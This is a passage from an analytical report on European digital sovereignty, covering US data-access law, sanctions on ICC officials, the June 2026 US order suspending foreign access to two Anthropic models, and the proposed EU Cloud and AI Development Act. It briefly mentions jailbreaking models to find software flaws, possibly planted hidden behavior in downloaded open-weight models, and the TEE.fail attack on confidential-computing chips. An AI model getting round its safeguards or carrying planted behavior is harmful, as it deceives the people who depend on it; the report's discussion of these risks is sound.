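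The Framework is not a secure basis for data transfers, though, because its American safeguards rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the Framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The General Court judged the adequacy decision on the facts of 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees the surveillance programs. The Commission can also suspend or repeal the decision if American protection weakens.

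Even a secure Framework would not address the hospital's main problem. The Framework lets companies lawfully send personal data to the United States, but it does not stop an American order for data that has stayed in Paris. It also does not cover trade secrets or a ministry's budget plans, which are not personal data. The Commission concedes in its proposal that the Framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns about dependence on third-country providers".

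### A Canadian order for data in France

European ownership doesn't fully solve the problem either. In April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered the French firm OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to identify the customers behind four internet addresses used by servers in France, Britain and Australia. Canada's federal police wanted the information for a national security investigation. They asked for subscriber details and connection records, but not the content of any files.

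The French parent objected that it had no offices or staff in Canada and that its subsidiary did not control the data. It also cited France's blocking statute, which forbids companies from giving certain business information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels. France offered to speed up a request under its treaty with Canada. The judge still upheld the order, as a Canadian privacy lawyer recounts in privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025). He reasoned that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it ran data centers there and presented itself online as one global business. He accepted that the blocking statute applied but saw little real risk to the company because France rarely enforced it.

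The lawyer thinks the decision is wrong. He points out that the leading precedent on "virtual presence" concerned Craigslist, an American website that had told the police it would comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud rejected the court's authority from the start. He also objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that a judge should not discount a foreign law just because prosecutors seldom use it. The objection about precedent seems strong. The objection about control matters less in practice, because the judge also claimed authority over the parent, which undoubtedly had the data.

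In summer 2026, OVHcloud announced that it and its subsidiary faced charges of disobeying the order and obstructing justice, according to CyberInsider. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) still described prosecution as a risk, but the company's own statement is better evidence. OVHcloud says it will fight both charges.

### The American defense

The Canadian case supports the argument, made by American officials since 2018, that many countries claim the same power to demand data stored abroad. The State Department told its diplomats to press this argument again in November 2026. The law firm Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* lists a British statute on overseas production orders and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which lets a court in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce data wherever it is stored. McMillan's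 *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes an earlier case in which a Quebec court ordered Snapchat to produce data held in California.

Defenders also argue that the requests are narrow. A warrant under the CLOUD Act names an account, an independent judge must approve it, and probable cause is a demanding test by international standards. The treaty route that critics prefer is slow; an American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. European police also depend on American companies' cooperation. Google told the French inquiry that it receives nearly 15,000 French requests a year and answers 80% of them.

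This is a good defense of criminal warrants for content. It works less well for subscriber records, which prosecutors can get without a judge, and it does not apply to Section 702, under which no judge considers the individual target. Better supervision also could not meet the objection that an American judge applying American law weighs French interests against American ones, and that the French patient may never hear of the case. Most hospitals are unlikely to face such an order, but a government that has to plan for a period of bad relations with Washington will give the risk more weight.

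### Encryption, and what a model must read

If the provider cannot read the data, an order to hand it over achieves little. AWS emphasized this at the French inquiry, arguing that a company can be required to supply only what it can technically access.

Cloud companies encrypt stored files by default, but AWS, for example, also manages the keys by default. This encryption protects the hospital against someone who steals a disk. To protect itself against a court order, the hospital has to keep the key on its own equipment or with a company outside American reach. But if it loses the key, it loses the files. Neither Microsoft nor AWS could tell the inquiry how many customers use the strongest arrangements.

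Holding the encryption key no longer protects the letter once the hospital wants an AI model to summarize it, because the model ordinarily has to process the text unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption would remove this problem by letting a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. But it requires far more computation, and AWS said it had no widely available version.

Confidential computing is the more practical answer. It relies on processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the chip, so that the operator's staff and other software on the machine see only scrambled data. It works roughly like this:

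1. The chip measures the software that has been loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware.
2. The hospital's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version it expects.
3. If they match, the service releases the key to the protected area of the chip. If anyone has altered the software, it does not.
4. The model reads the letter inside the protected area and returns an encrypted summary.

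Microsoft says it has offered services of this kind since 2017. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft could not supply data protected this way, even if ordered to. AWS makes a similar claim for Nitro, the system that separates its staff from customers' data. No outside body confirmed either claim at the hearing.

The protection depends on the chip, and in October 2025 academic researchers showed how it can fail. In an attack called TEE.fail, they placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and extracted the keys that sign the measurements. An attacker with those keys can make an unsafe machine look safe. Chip makers don't promise to protect against people with physical access to a server, and the operator of a data center has physical access to every server in it.

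The hospital also gains little if text extraction or safety monitoring runs outside the protected area. The provider usually writes the software that the chip measures, and it is an open question whether an American court could order the provider to write a version that leaks data. The FBI made a similar request in 2016, when it asked Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone, but it withdrew the request after finding another way to unlock the phone.

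### Sovereign clouds and SecNumCloud

The hyperscalers also sell European customers cloud services run by separate operators. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centers in Germany. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS, and only European staff operate it, with their own copy of the source code. It offers more than 100 services, including AI. Amazon still owns it, so an American court could order Amazon to produce data from it. The outcome would depend on whether Amazon controls the data its German company holds. The separate staff and keys give Amazon a better argument that it lacks control than it would have for an ordinary data center in Frankfurt, but no court has tested that argument.

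In France, Microsoft and Google instead licensed their software to French operators. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud and office software on a separate network. Thales, the defense company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's software. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has a non-voting observer's seat. Google delivers each update to a quarantined server, and Thales decides whether to install it.

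Both were designed to qualify for SecNumCloud, a French certificate that requires providers to be at least 61% EU-owned, with no single non-EU shareholder holding more than 24% of the capital or votes. Providers must also have their headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. Google's representative told the inquiry that these rules meant Google itself could never qualify. The Commission's proposed law would also grade cloud services on their independence from non-EU control, using four Union assurance levels.

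S3NS obtained the certificate for about thirty services in December 2025, after five years' work. In May 2026 Bleu was still waiting for its certificate. S3NS did not yet offer Google's main AI services, which Google expected to be available by the end of the year. A French hospital that wanted Google's AI on a certified cloud had to wait, or use a French provider such as Outscale, which sells AI services on its own cloud.

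French competitors accept that these hybrids deal with most of the legal problem, but say they still depend on foreign technology. At an earlier hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026), Outscale's chief executive, Philippe Miltin, distinguished between dependence on foreign law, foreign staff and foreign technology. S3NS has French staff and a French owner, but it needs Google's updates. Thales has promised to keep the service running for twelve months if those updates stop.

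The ownership limits would not have protected OVHcloud in the Canadian case. The company is French-controlled, and some of its services hold the certificate. The judge relied on its business in Canada, and an American judge could reason the same way about any European cloud company with American operations. A provider that did business only in France would be much safer from foreign courts. But OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, told the same hearing that a cloud company's investments are too large for one country's customers to repay.

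## Fear of being cut off from American AI, and the US response

The Paris hospital also has to plan for losing its American AI service. Sanctions or export controls can end the service within hours, and holding its own encryption keys would not help the hospital then. An American order for data, by contrast, leaves the service running, and the hospital may never hear of it. Protecting against one risk can increase the other. A spare copy of the patients' letters in another country guards against loss, but it gives one more government a chance to demand them.

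### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and genocide. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and his former defense minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support", as Quell reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025).

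Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not answer her questions. Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial but would not explain how Khan's access had ended.

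These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft denied cutting off the court, while the court's staff had described one man losing his account. It is unclear who decided to disconnect him. At a British parliamentary hearing in February 2026, Microsoft's witness said the company never had to terminate its agreement with the ICC (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologized for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company still maintains that the ICC made the decisions about users' access.

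Microsoft's version may well be true, but it does little to reassure other customers. Even if the court disconnected its own prosecutor, Microsoft faced criminal penalties for serving him at the time. That threat applied wherever the mail server was located, because the sanctions covered the prosecutor and anyone under American jurisdiction who helped him.

By August 2026 the expanded US sanctions list included nine of the court's eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors and Khan, by then the former prosecutor, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *ICC condemns latest US sanctions against its president and prosecutor*. In The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), sanctioned judges told a reporter about cancelled credit cards and closed Google accounts.

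The court itself has kept its American suppliers so far. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer quoted in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, said the sanctions had made the court's work harder without stopping it. He expects sanctions on the whole court, which Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025, to "bring things to a halt". The prosecutors manage their evidence with software from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract, and store it in a system from a Boston company. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office, which is probably easier to replace than the evidence systems, with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

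Suppliers may also cut off a customer when the law does not clearly require it, which lawyers call overcompliance. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Indian law did not recognize those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Decisions made outside Washington can therefore also lead an American supplier to cut off a customer.

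Microsoft had tried to calm European customers before the Khan story broke. In April 2025 Smith promised that the company would go to court against any government order to stop its cloud operations in Europe. If it lost, it would put continuity arrangements in place, including a backup copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use (Chan, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*, 2025). The promise offers some protection against an order to shut down a region, but it would not have helped Khan, since nobody ordered Microsoft to stop operating in Europe. After his case, Microsoft's lawyers reportedly concluded that the company only supplies a platform and that customers must decide which of their employees may use it. The US Treasury, which enforces sanctions, might disagree.

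### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users from two AI models, which affected far more people than the sanctions on the court had.

On June 2, Trump took a milder step, signing an executive order that asked federal agencies to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, and the government would test the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The law firm Taft's note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing.

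Ten days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was available only to selected organizations, and Fable was a version for the general public with more safety filters. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would therefore disable both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

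The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Outsiders could not judge the security claim because the letter gave no details. Even if the government was right, a hospital abroad would have had no time to prepare.

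In late June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic promised to show the government future models before release and to assign research teams to its concerns.

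The controls had covered more than exports from the United States. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the withdrawal letter said a license was no longer needed for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. In American export law, a reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. A model running on a server in Lyon would still have been subject to these controls, and transferring it from one French organization to another could have needed a US license.

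On June 25 news came out that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied and described the arrangement as voluntary, but not how it preferred to release models. The limits ended in early July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official then disputed that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying the company had never needed any.

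An order to Anthropic is legally very different from a request to OpenAI, but a foreign customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would hardly have noticed the difference.

### The "kill switch" argument

European politicians had warned for some time that Washington could switch off American technology, and in June they got an example. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member from the Parliament's largest group, warned against depending on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Technology executives in Asia used the disruption to advertise their own products. These reactions come from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*.

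The phrase is not literally accurate, because the government had no device for disabling the models and relied on a company obeying a letter. The episode was also limited, lasting less than three weeks. American customers lost the models too, and the government did not use the cutoff to extract a concession from an ally. A hospital that used Fable could have switched to an older Claude model that evening and received slightly worse summaries.

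But Grudler was right about the practical effect. The government needed no new law and gave foreign customers no notice or hearing. An administration that wanted to pressure a particular country could presumably write a narrower letter, and the companies would have to obey it until a court ruled otherwise.

### What American officials told other governments

On June 23, while Fable was still offline everywhere, the State Department published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Helberg objects to a United Nations program that would help every country acquire a minimum of its own computers, data and models for AI.

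He argues from business, where a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and earns almost nothing, while one that invents something new has the market to itself. He thinks the same is true of countries. If forty governments each pay for a sovereign cloud and a national model, he expects them to get forty small copies of last year's technology, in markets that cannot support even one. He thinks they should instead buy the best technology from trusted partners and concentrate on what they build on top of it. His example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no maker of the main radio equipment, so it bought from allies and concentrated on cloud computing, software and AI.

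Helberg's economic argument is fairly persuasive, since training a leading model costs a great deal and most countries would do it badly. But governments that fear a cutoff are paying for insurance, as countries do when they keep oil reserves that earn nothing. The 5G example also weakens his case. The United States bought from allies partly because it had ruled out Huawei, a Chinese supplier, over concern that Beijing could give the company orders. European officials now judge American suppliers by whether Washington could give them orders. Helberg does not mention the directive that had taken Fable offline eleven days earlier.

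Secretary of State Marco Rubio addressed the cutoff more directly in a July 16 cable to American diplomats worldwide, which Reuters reviewed. He told them to say that requiring a 30-day testing window or "pausing narrow uses" of a powerful technology "is not a 'Kill Switch'". He also told them to oppose digital sovereignty measures, by which he meant localization rules, limits on American companies' market access, fees for using networks, and local rules on content. Diplomats were to present American AI as the best available and building rival systems as a waste of money.

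Rubio's statement does not describe the events of June very well. The testing window in Trump's executive order was voluntary. The directive to Anthropic barred all foreigners from using two models, which went far beyond pausing narrow uses. Rubio mentioned neither the company nor the directive. He would have had a better case if he had admitted what happened and offered allies some protection against a repeat, such as a notice period or an exemption for hospitals.

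His cable of November 23 dealt with the other fear, disclosure of data. Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and to raise it with their counterparts by December 19. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats* (2026) lists his three points:

- American law has safeguards, including oversight by the Justice Department and review by judges.
- Many other countries claim similar powers over data abroad.
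- The CLOUD Act is unlike Chinese law, which makes companies hand over data without due process or appeal.

Rubio named France's SecNumCloud certificate, the EU's proposed cloud law and a debate in Malaysia as signs that the objections were spreading. He feared that these objections would become rules that kept American companies out of public contracts. His contrast with China is fair for criminal warrants but weaker for intelligence surveillance under Section 702. Even a complete answer on disclosure would not address the cutoff problem.

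The November cable was at least the fourth in a series. Rubio had earlier told diplomats to campaign against the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, and in early 2026 against data localization in general.

### Trade agreements that limit localization

Treaties give the United States a stronger tool than talking points. Its 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico forbids each country from requiring companies to use or build computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. A digital trade agreement with Japan, signed in 2019, contains a similar ban. So does the trans-Pacific agreement, which the United States helped negotiate but left in 2017, although its members may depart from the ban for a legitimate public policy aim.

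These bans have a large gap. The North American one exempts government purchasing and information that a government holds, so a ministry may require local servers for its own records. A separate chapter covers banks and permits a local storage rule if regulators cannot otherwise get the access they need.

No comparable treaty binds the EU toward the United States. In a joint statement of August 2025, the two sides promised to address "unjustified" barriers to digital trade, and the EU said it would not adopt network usage fees, but they did not ban localization. A ban like the North American one would not cover public purchasing, which is the main way SecNumCloud and the proposed EU law work. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement is a more likely basis for an American complaint. It restricts discrimination against suppliers because of foreign ownership, but it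 has an exception for national security that European governments would certainly invoke.

American policy has not been consistent either. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such bans in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate large technology companies. The US Defense Department also requires its cloud contractors to keep its data on American territory unless it permits storage elsewhere.

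### The threatened tax on data centers abroad

At a White House press conference on November 20, three days before the cable, Trump announced a policy that would make it harder for American companies to satisfy foreign governments. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said. He then said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He said he had not yet told his own officials about the policy (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026).

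Trump gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would pay. He mentioned one project, in Finland, without naming the company. Google is the obvious candidate, because it announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites, as Stan notes in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026). Trump also did not name a legal authority for the tax, according to a photo caption in Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech* (2026). The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, so he would need a new statute or an existing law that he could interpret broadly enough to cover the tax. The White House repeated his remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy.

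The tax is not a settled plan, but a company choosing between Finland and Texas now has another reason to wait or to choose Texas.

Trump's stated reason was that otherwise "China will take all of" the data centers. It is not clear how China would take a Google data center in Finland. A tax could help Chinese cloud companies by raising the price of American services in countries that require local processing. Trump also wants data centers built in the United States. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, describe host communities across the country turning against data centers, partly over electricity prices. Trump told those communities to accept the buildings and make the developers pay.

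The threat also weakens Rubio's argument. In July he had his diplomats say that American companies "can build large, independent AI infrastructure" with secure supply chains. A foreign government that wants American AI on its soil needs an American company either to build there or to let a local company run the model. If building abroad becomes expensive and Washington also opposes localization, American companies can only offer a service run from the United States, which does the least to calm the fear of a cutoff.

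### What a domestic data center leaves in place

If an American company builds a data center in France and runs its own model there for the hospital, the hospital's requests no longer depend on undersea cables or pass through a third country. The French government also gains some bargaining power, since it could fine the operator or even seize the building. But seizing the data center would not keep the AI running for long if the staff who know the system stopped work and the developer revoked the credentials that the software checks when it starts.

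The table compares that arrangement with a French company running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download.

| What the service needs | American company runs its own model in France | French company runs an open-weight model in France |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and stored files | Under French control | Under French control |
| Operator | Must obey American orders | Exposed only through its American business, if any |
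| Model weights | The developer can withdraw them | A downloaded copy keeps working |
| Logins and license checks | Often run by the provider, sometimes from abroad | Local, if the company designs them that way |
| Software updates | Supplied by the American company | Partly open source, but chip software comes from the chip maker |
| New and replacement chips | Mostly American designs, subject to export controls | Mostly American designs, subject to export controls |

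These dependencies would cause trouble at very different speeds. An order to the operator or the model's developer can stop the service the same day, as it did on June 12. If only the updates stop, the system keeps running but accumulates unpatched security flaws, which a hospital might tolerate for some months.

A chip embargo does harm even more slowly, as machines fail and demand grows. Installed accelerators keep working, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Russia's existing AI computers kept running when Western export controls cut off its chip supply.

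A domestic data center therefore offers the least protection against the fastest danger, unless its operator is outside American reach and has a usable copy of the model. France's licensed clouds have such an operator, but a closed American model running on them would still be subject to the developer's terms, and American export controls can apply to the model itself wherever it runs.

### Whether open-weight models change the answer

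Open-weight models considerably reduce the risk of being cut off, at least for the hospital. Once the hospital or a French provider has downloaded the model, the developer cannot switch it off. American export rules generally do not cover software that is already public. The US government could stop an American developer from publishing its next model, but it could not recall copies of those already released. An open model also addresses the disclosure risk, provided that the operator is outside the reach of American courts.

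The hospital would give up some quality by doing this. The models at the center of the June dispute were closed, and open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. The gap may not matter for summarizing a letter, but it matters much more to a security agency that wants to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. That kind of work made Washington nervous about Mythos.

Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Using one does not send data to China if the machine running it has no connection to the developer, and neither Beijing nor Washington can withdraw a downloaded file. The hospital would still depend on Chinese companies for later versions, and it could not easily check the file for hidden biases or deliberately planted behavior, because nobody can read a model's numbers the way a programmer reads code.

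Helberg's objection is weakest here. A country could protect itself against a cutoff without building a national copy of everything. It could normally use the best American model and keep an open one ready on machines that a local company runs. The hospital would have to test the second model on its own letters in advance and train its doctors to expect a different style of summary. Somebody would also have to pay for accelerators that sit partly idle, because after a sudden cutoff every other hospital in France would want the same machines at once.

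## The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Hospitals buy AI services under purchasing rules that their governments and the EU have written. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing those rules through the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act, which has not yet been adopted, would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet a minimum standard of independence from foreign control, with a higher standard for services used in sensitive work. It would also speed up data center construction.

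### The Commission's diagnosis

The European Commission sees two problems. The EU has too few data centers, so European companies send important work to foreign hyperscalers. European cloud companies have also lost much of their home market. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies hold more than 70%. Because the market is growing fast, European providers could lose share while selling more every year.

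*Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the EU's shortage of data center capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud providers as stages of one value chain, because cloud services need data centers. But a measure that solves one problem may not solve the other. If Amazon builds a data center in Spain, for example, the EU gains capacity but remains just as dependent on Amazon.

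The Commission writes that earlier privacy enforcement "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes" and that data localization met only some of the needs of public bodies. The new proposal therefore grades cloud services on who controls them as well as where their machines are.

### The earlier fight over the EUCS

The EU had already tried once to make foreign control a criterion in a common standard. In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a security certificate for cloud services (EUCS). ENISA's first draft, in December 2020, dealt with technical security. France then pressed for the top grade to require immunity from non-EU law, as its own SecNumCloud certificate does. Later drafts reserved that grade for companies with EU headquarters and no foreign control.

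France had a particular reason to insist on ownership rules. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a European certificate replaces national ones that cover the same services, so an EUCS without ownership rules could have ended SecNumCloud. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries objected that a company's ownership is a poor guide to how secure its computers are, and that their public bodies would lose access to good American services. They also thought the choice was too political for a technical committee to make. American companies lobbied against the ownership rules too.

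In March 2024 a new draft dropped the ownership rules. Providers would only have to disclose where they store and process data and which countries' laws apply to them. European companies including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom protested. National experts put off their vote, and the Commission has still not adopted the scheme.

The Commission says the episode showed that cybersecurity and sovereignty need separate rules. Its proposal moves foreign control into a law that Parliament and national governments vote on, and leaves technical security to the EUCS, where work is to resume. The separation is incomplete because the three higher grades in the new Act each require a certificate under the EUCS, which is unfinished. Until the scheme is in place, national certificates apply in countries that have them. In France that could mean SecNumCloud, whose ownership limits are stricter than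 the Act's own rule for the second grade, although auditors may accept other evidence.

### The four Union assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria. A service must meet the criteria for the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. "In the Union" means anywhere in the EU. The Commission does not want member states to confine data to their own territory, so the levels give a Paris hospital no basis for insisting on a data center in France.

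Level 1 is mostly about location. The provider must be established in the EU and keep its machines and its customers' data there, including the usage records that cloud software collects. The public body can expressly ask for something else. Support staff may work outside the EU if the provider can trace what they do. It is unclear how much data they could see, since European privacy regulators count remote access as a transfer of data. The provider may have foreign owners if their home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese providers but not American ones. The provider assesses itself, and a national authority checks the evidence unless the provider is a small or medium-sized company.

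Level 2 allows foreign ownership but tries to make it harmless. Everyone who runs the service must work in the EU, all technical support must take place there, and the provider must have staff who are EU citizens available if the customer wants them. A foreign-controlled provider must also show that neither its owner nor its owner's government can read customer data, interrupt the service, or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. If the service uses foreign software, the provider must block remote features that could disrupt the service, have the source code of security-relevant parts audited, and plan how to switch if the supplier failed or a foreign state restricted it. An independent auditor checks all this and reviews it every year.

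Level 3 is the first level to exclude foreign-controlled providers. Staff must be EU citizens, and no foreign state or company may control the provider or any direct subcontractor that may need access to sensitive information. Auditors examine every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes. They also look at vetoes, board seats, loans and long supply contracts, any of which could give an outsider control without a majority of shares. Providers may still use foreign software, with the level 2 safeguards.

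Level 4 applies the same approach to software, so no foreign state or company may have effective control over how the software components are designed, maintained or developed. It also requires the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate, and sensitive data must stay in the EU even if the customer would allow it to leave.

The Commission could open level 3, but not level 4, to companies from "associated" countries. Such a country needs an EU adequacy decision on privacy, an open cloud market and equal access for EU companies to its public contracts. It must also lack the power to make a provider hand over data in conflict with EU rules, cut off a service, or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognize. The United States fails the last test, as its sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor showed, and its export controls of June 2026 would also count against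 it. Read literally, the condition on sanctions could even exclude close partners such as Britain, which has its own sanctions policy, so the Commission would have to decide how literally to read it.

None of the four levels covers hardware, so a level 4 provider could run entirely on Nvidia's chips. The levels also appear not to cover the AI model. The Act's definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system but leaves out "the AI system itself and its underlying model". On a plain reading, a French company could offer a closed American model at level 3 even though the US government could order the developer to withdraw it. The US government gave Anthropic an order of that kind nine days after the Commission published the proposed Act. If auditors decided to treat the model as software, the provider would at least need a plan for replacing it.

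### A hospital authority buys an AI service

Suppose the Paris hospital belongs to a public hospital authority that wants an AI service to summarize patients' letters. France, rather than the authority, would choose the level. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, France would have to list the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve "public order". The listed activities can come from defense, policing, justice and border control, and from the sectors in the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which include healthcare. France would then give each listed activity level 2, 3 or 4, and everything else would get level 1.

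For each activity, French officials would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen to public order if a foreign state obtained the data or the service stopped. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* explains that the criteria for the levels are the same across the EU, but each member state carries out its own assessment.

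France might decide that appointment reminders can stay at level 1, that summaries of patients' letters need level 2, and that the ambulance dispatch system needs level 3. These are invented examples of the kind of decision the Act calls for. The table lists some services the authority might consider and the highest level each could plausibly reach.

| Service | Highest level it could plausibly reach | What stands in the way of more |
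|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Microsoft's "Global" deployment | None, unless the authority expressly asks for processing abroad | The letter may leave the EU |
| The same model in an ordinary Microsoft region in the EU | Level 1 | American control, and any support from outside the EU |
| AI service on Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Level 2, if the auditor accepts its separation from Amazon | American ownership |
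| AI service on Bleu or S3NS | Level 3 | Microsoft or Google develops the software |
| Open-weight model on a French-owned cloud with its own software | Level 4 | Nothing in principle, but it must prove control over every component |

The Amazon entry is the least certain. Under the annexes, auditors look for separation that leaves a foreign-controlled provider "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data. Amazon's separate European staff help it show technical inability, but a company with an American parent will find it much harder to show that it is legally unable to comply. How auditors interpret the quoted phrase could decide more contracts than the ban on foreign control at level 3. A strict auditor might admit no American-owned service to level 2, while a lenient one might admit most of the "sovereign" products that hyperscalers now sell.

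The French joint arrangements have a better claim to level 3. According to a note in the annexes, joint ventures between EU and foreign companies can qualify, apparently at that level. Google's 5% stake in S3NS is just large enough for auditors to examine. They would also have to consider whether Thales depends so heavily on Google's updates that Google has a form of control.

European ownership does not fully shield a provider from foreign governments' requests either. From level 2 upward, an EU company with a foreign subsidiary must keep it legally and technically separate, and the subsidiary must forward any foreign government's request to the EU company. These rules only partly address the problem OVHcloud faced in Canada, where the judge claimed authority over the French parent directly.

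If France chose level 2 and the authority's current service fell short, it would have at most 12 months to move. It could depart from the required level only in exceptional cases:

- no recognized service can do the job;
- a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids;
- compliance would cost disproportionately more.

The first exception could apply broadly to AI. If doctors found that only one closed American model summarized handwritten notes reliably, and no recognized service offered that model, the authority could argue that it had no adequate alternative.

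### Points for European content

The Act would also require public bodies buying AI systems or innovative cloud services to give some credit for "Union added value" when they compare bids that meet the required level. A bidder would earn this credit by strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, using technology developed in the EU, doing the necessary innovation there, or running the service on hardware designed or made in the EU. The duty would apply whatever the contract is worth, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a note by the Belgian law firm Eubelius.

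The credit must be "ancillary and not decisive". The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, but only in the preamble, which does not bind buyers. Even 15 points can decide a close contest. If an American-owned bidder gets 92 of the other 105 points and 3 for added value, its total is 95. A French bidder with 84 and 13 gets 97 and wins, although it scored eight points lower on the other criteria.

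Foreign companies can also earn these points by doing research or buying equipment in Europe, though companies that already have their engineers there start with an advantage. The law firm Covington writes on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that the criterion could encourage global companies to do more of their work in Europe.

### More data centers, faster

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years and to meet the EU's full needs by 2035. The financial statement attached to the proposal gives an earlier date for the tripling, 2030.

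The main tool is the "acceleration zone". Every member state where companies are building data centers would have to designate at least one within six months of the Act's entry into force, taking account of power supply, network connections and the possible reuse of waste heat. The state would carry out the planning and environmental assessments once for the whole zone and issue a single baseline permit. A developer would then need further permits only for whatever the baseline did not cover. Authorities would have to finish the permit procedure within 12 months of receiving a complete application. Outside the zones, the Commission's goal is that by 2030 operators should get all their permits in under 18 months.

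The baseline permit does not cover connection to the electricity grid. In Europe's most crowded data center markets, developers often wait longer for power than for permission to build, so the 12-month limit may save them less time than expected. The Act requires member states to estimate each zone's energy needs and grid operators to plan for them, which should help over the years but does not set a connection date for developers.

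The Commission could also designate individual data centers as "strategic projects", which would make them candidates for national subsidies and EU funds. A project must meet two of five criteria:

- it supports essential public services such as healthcare or research;
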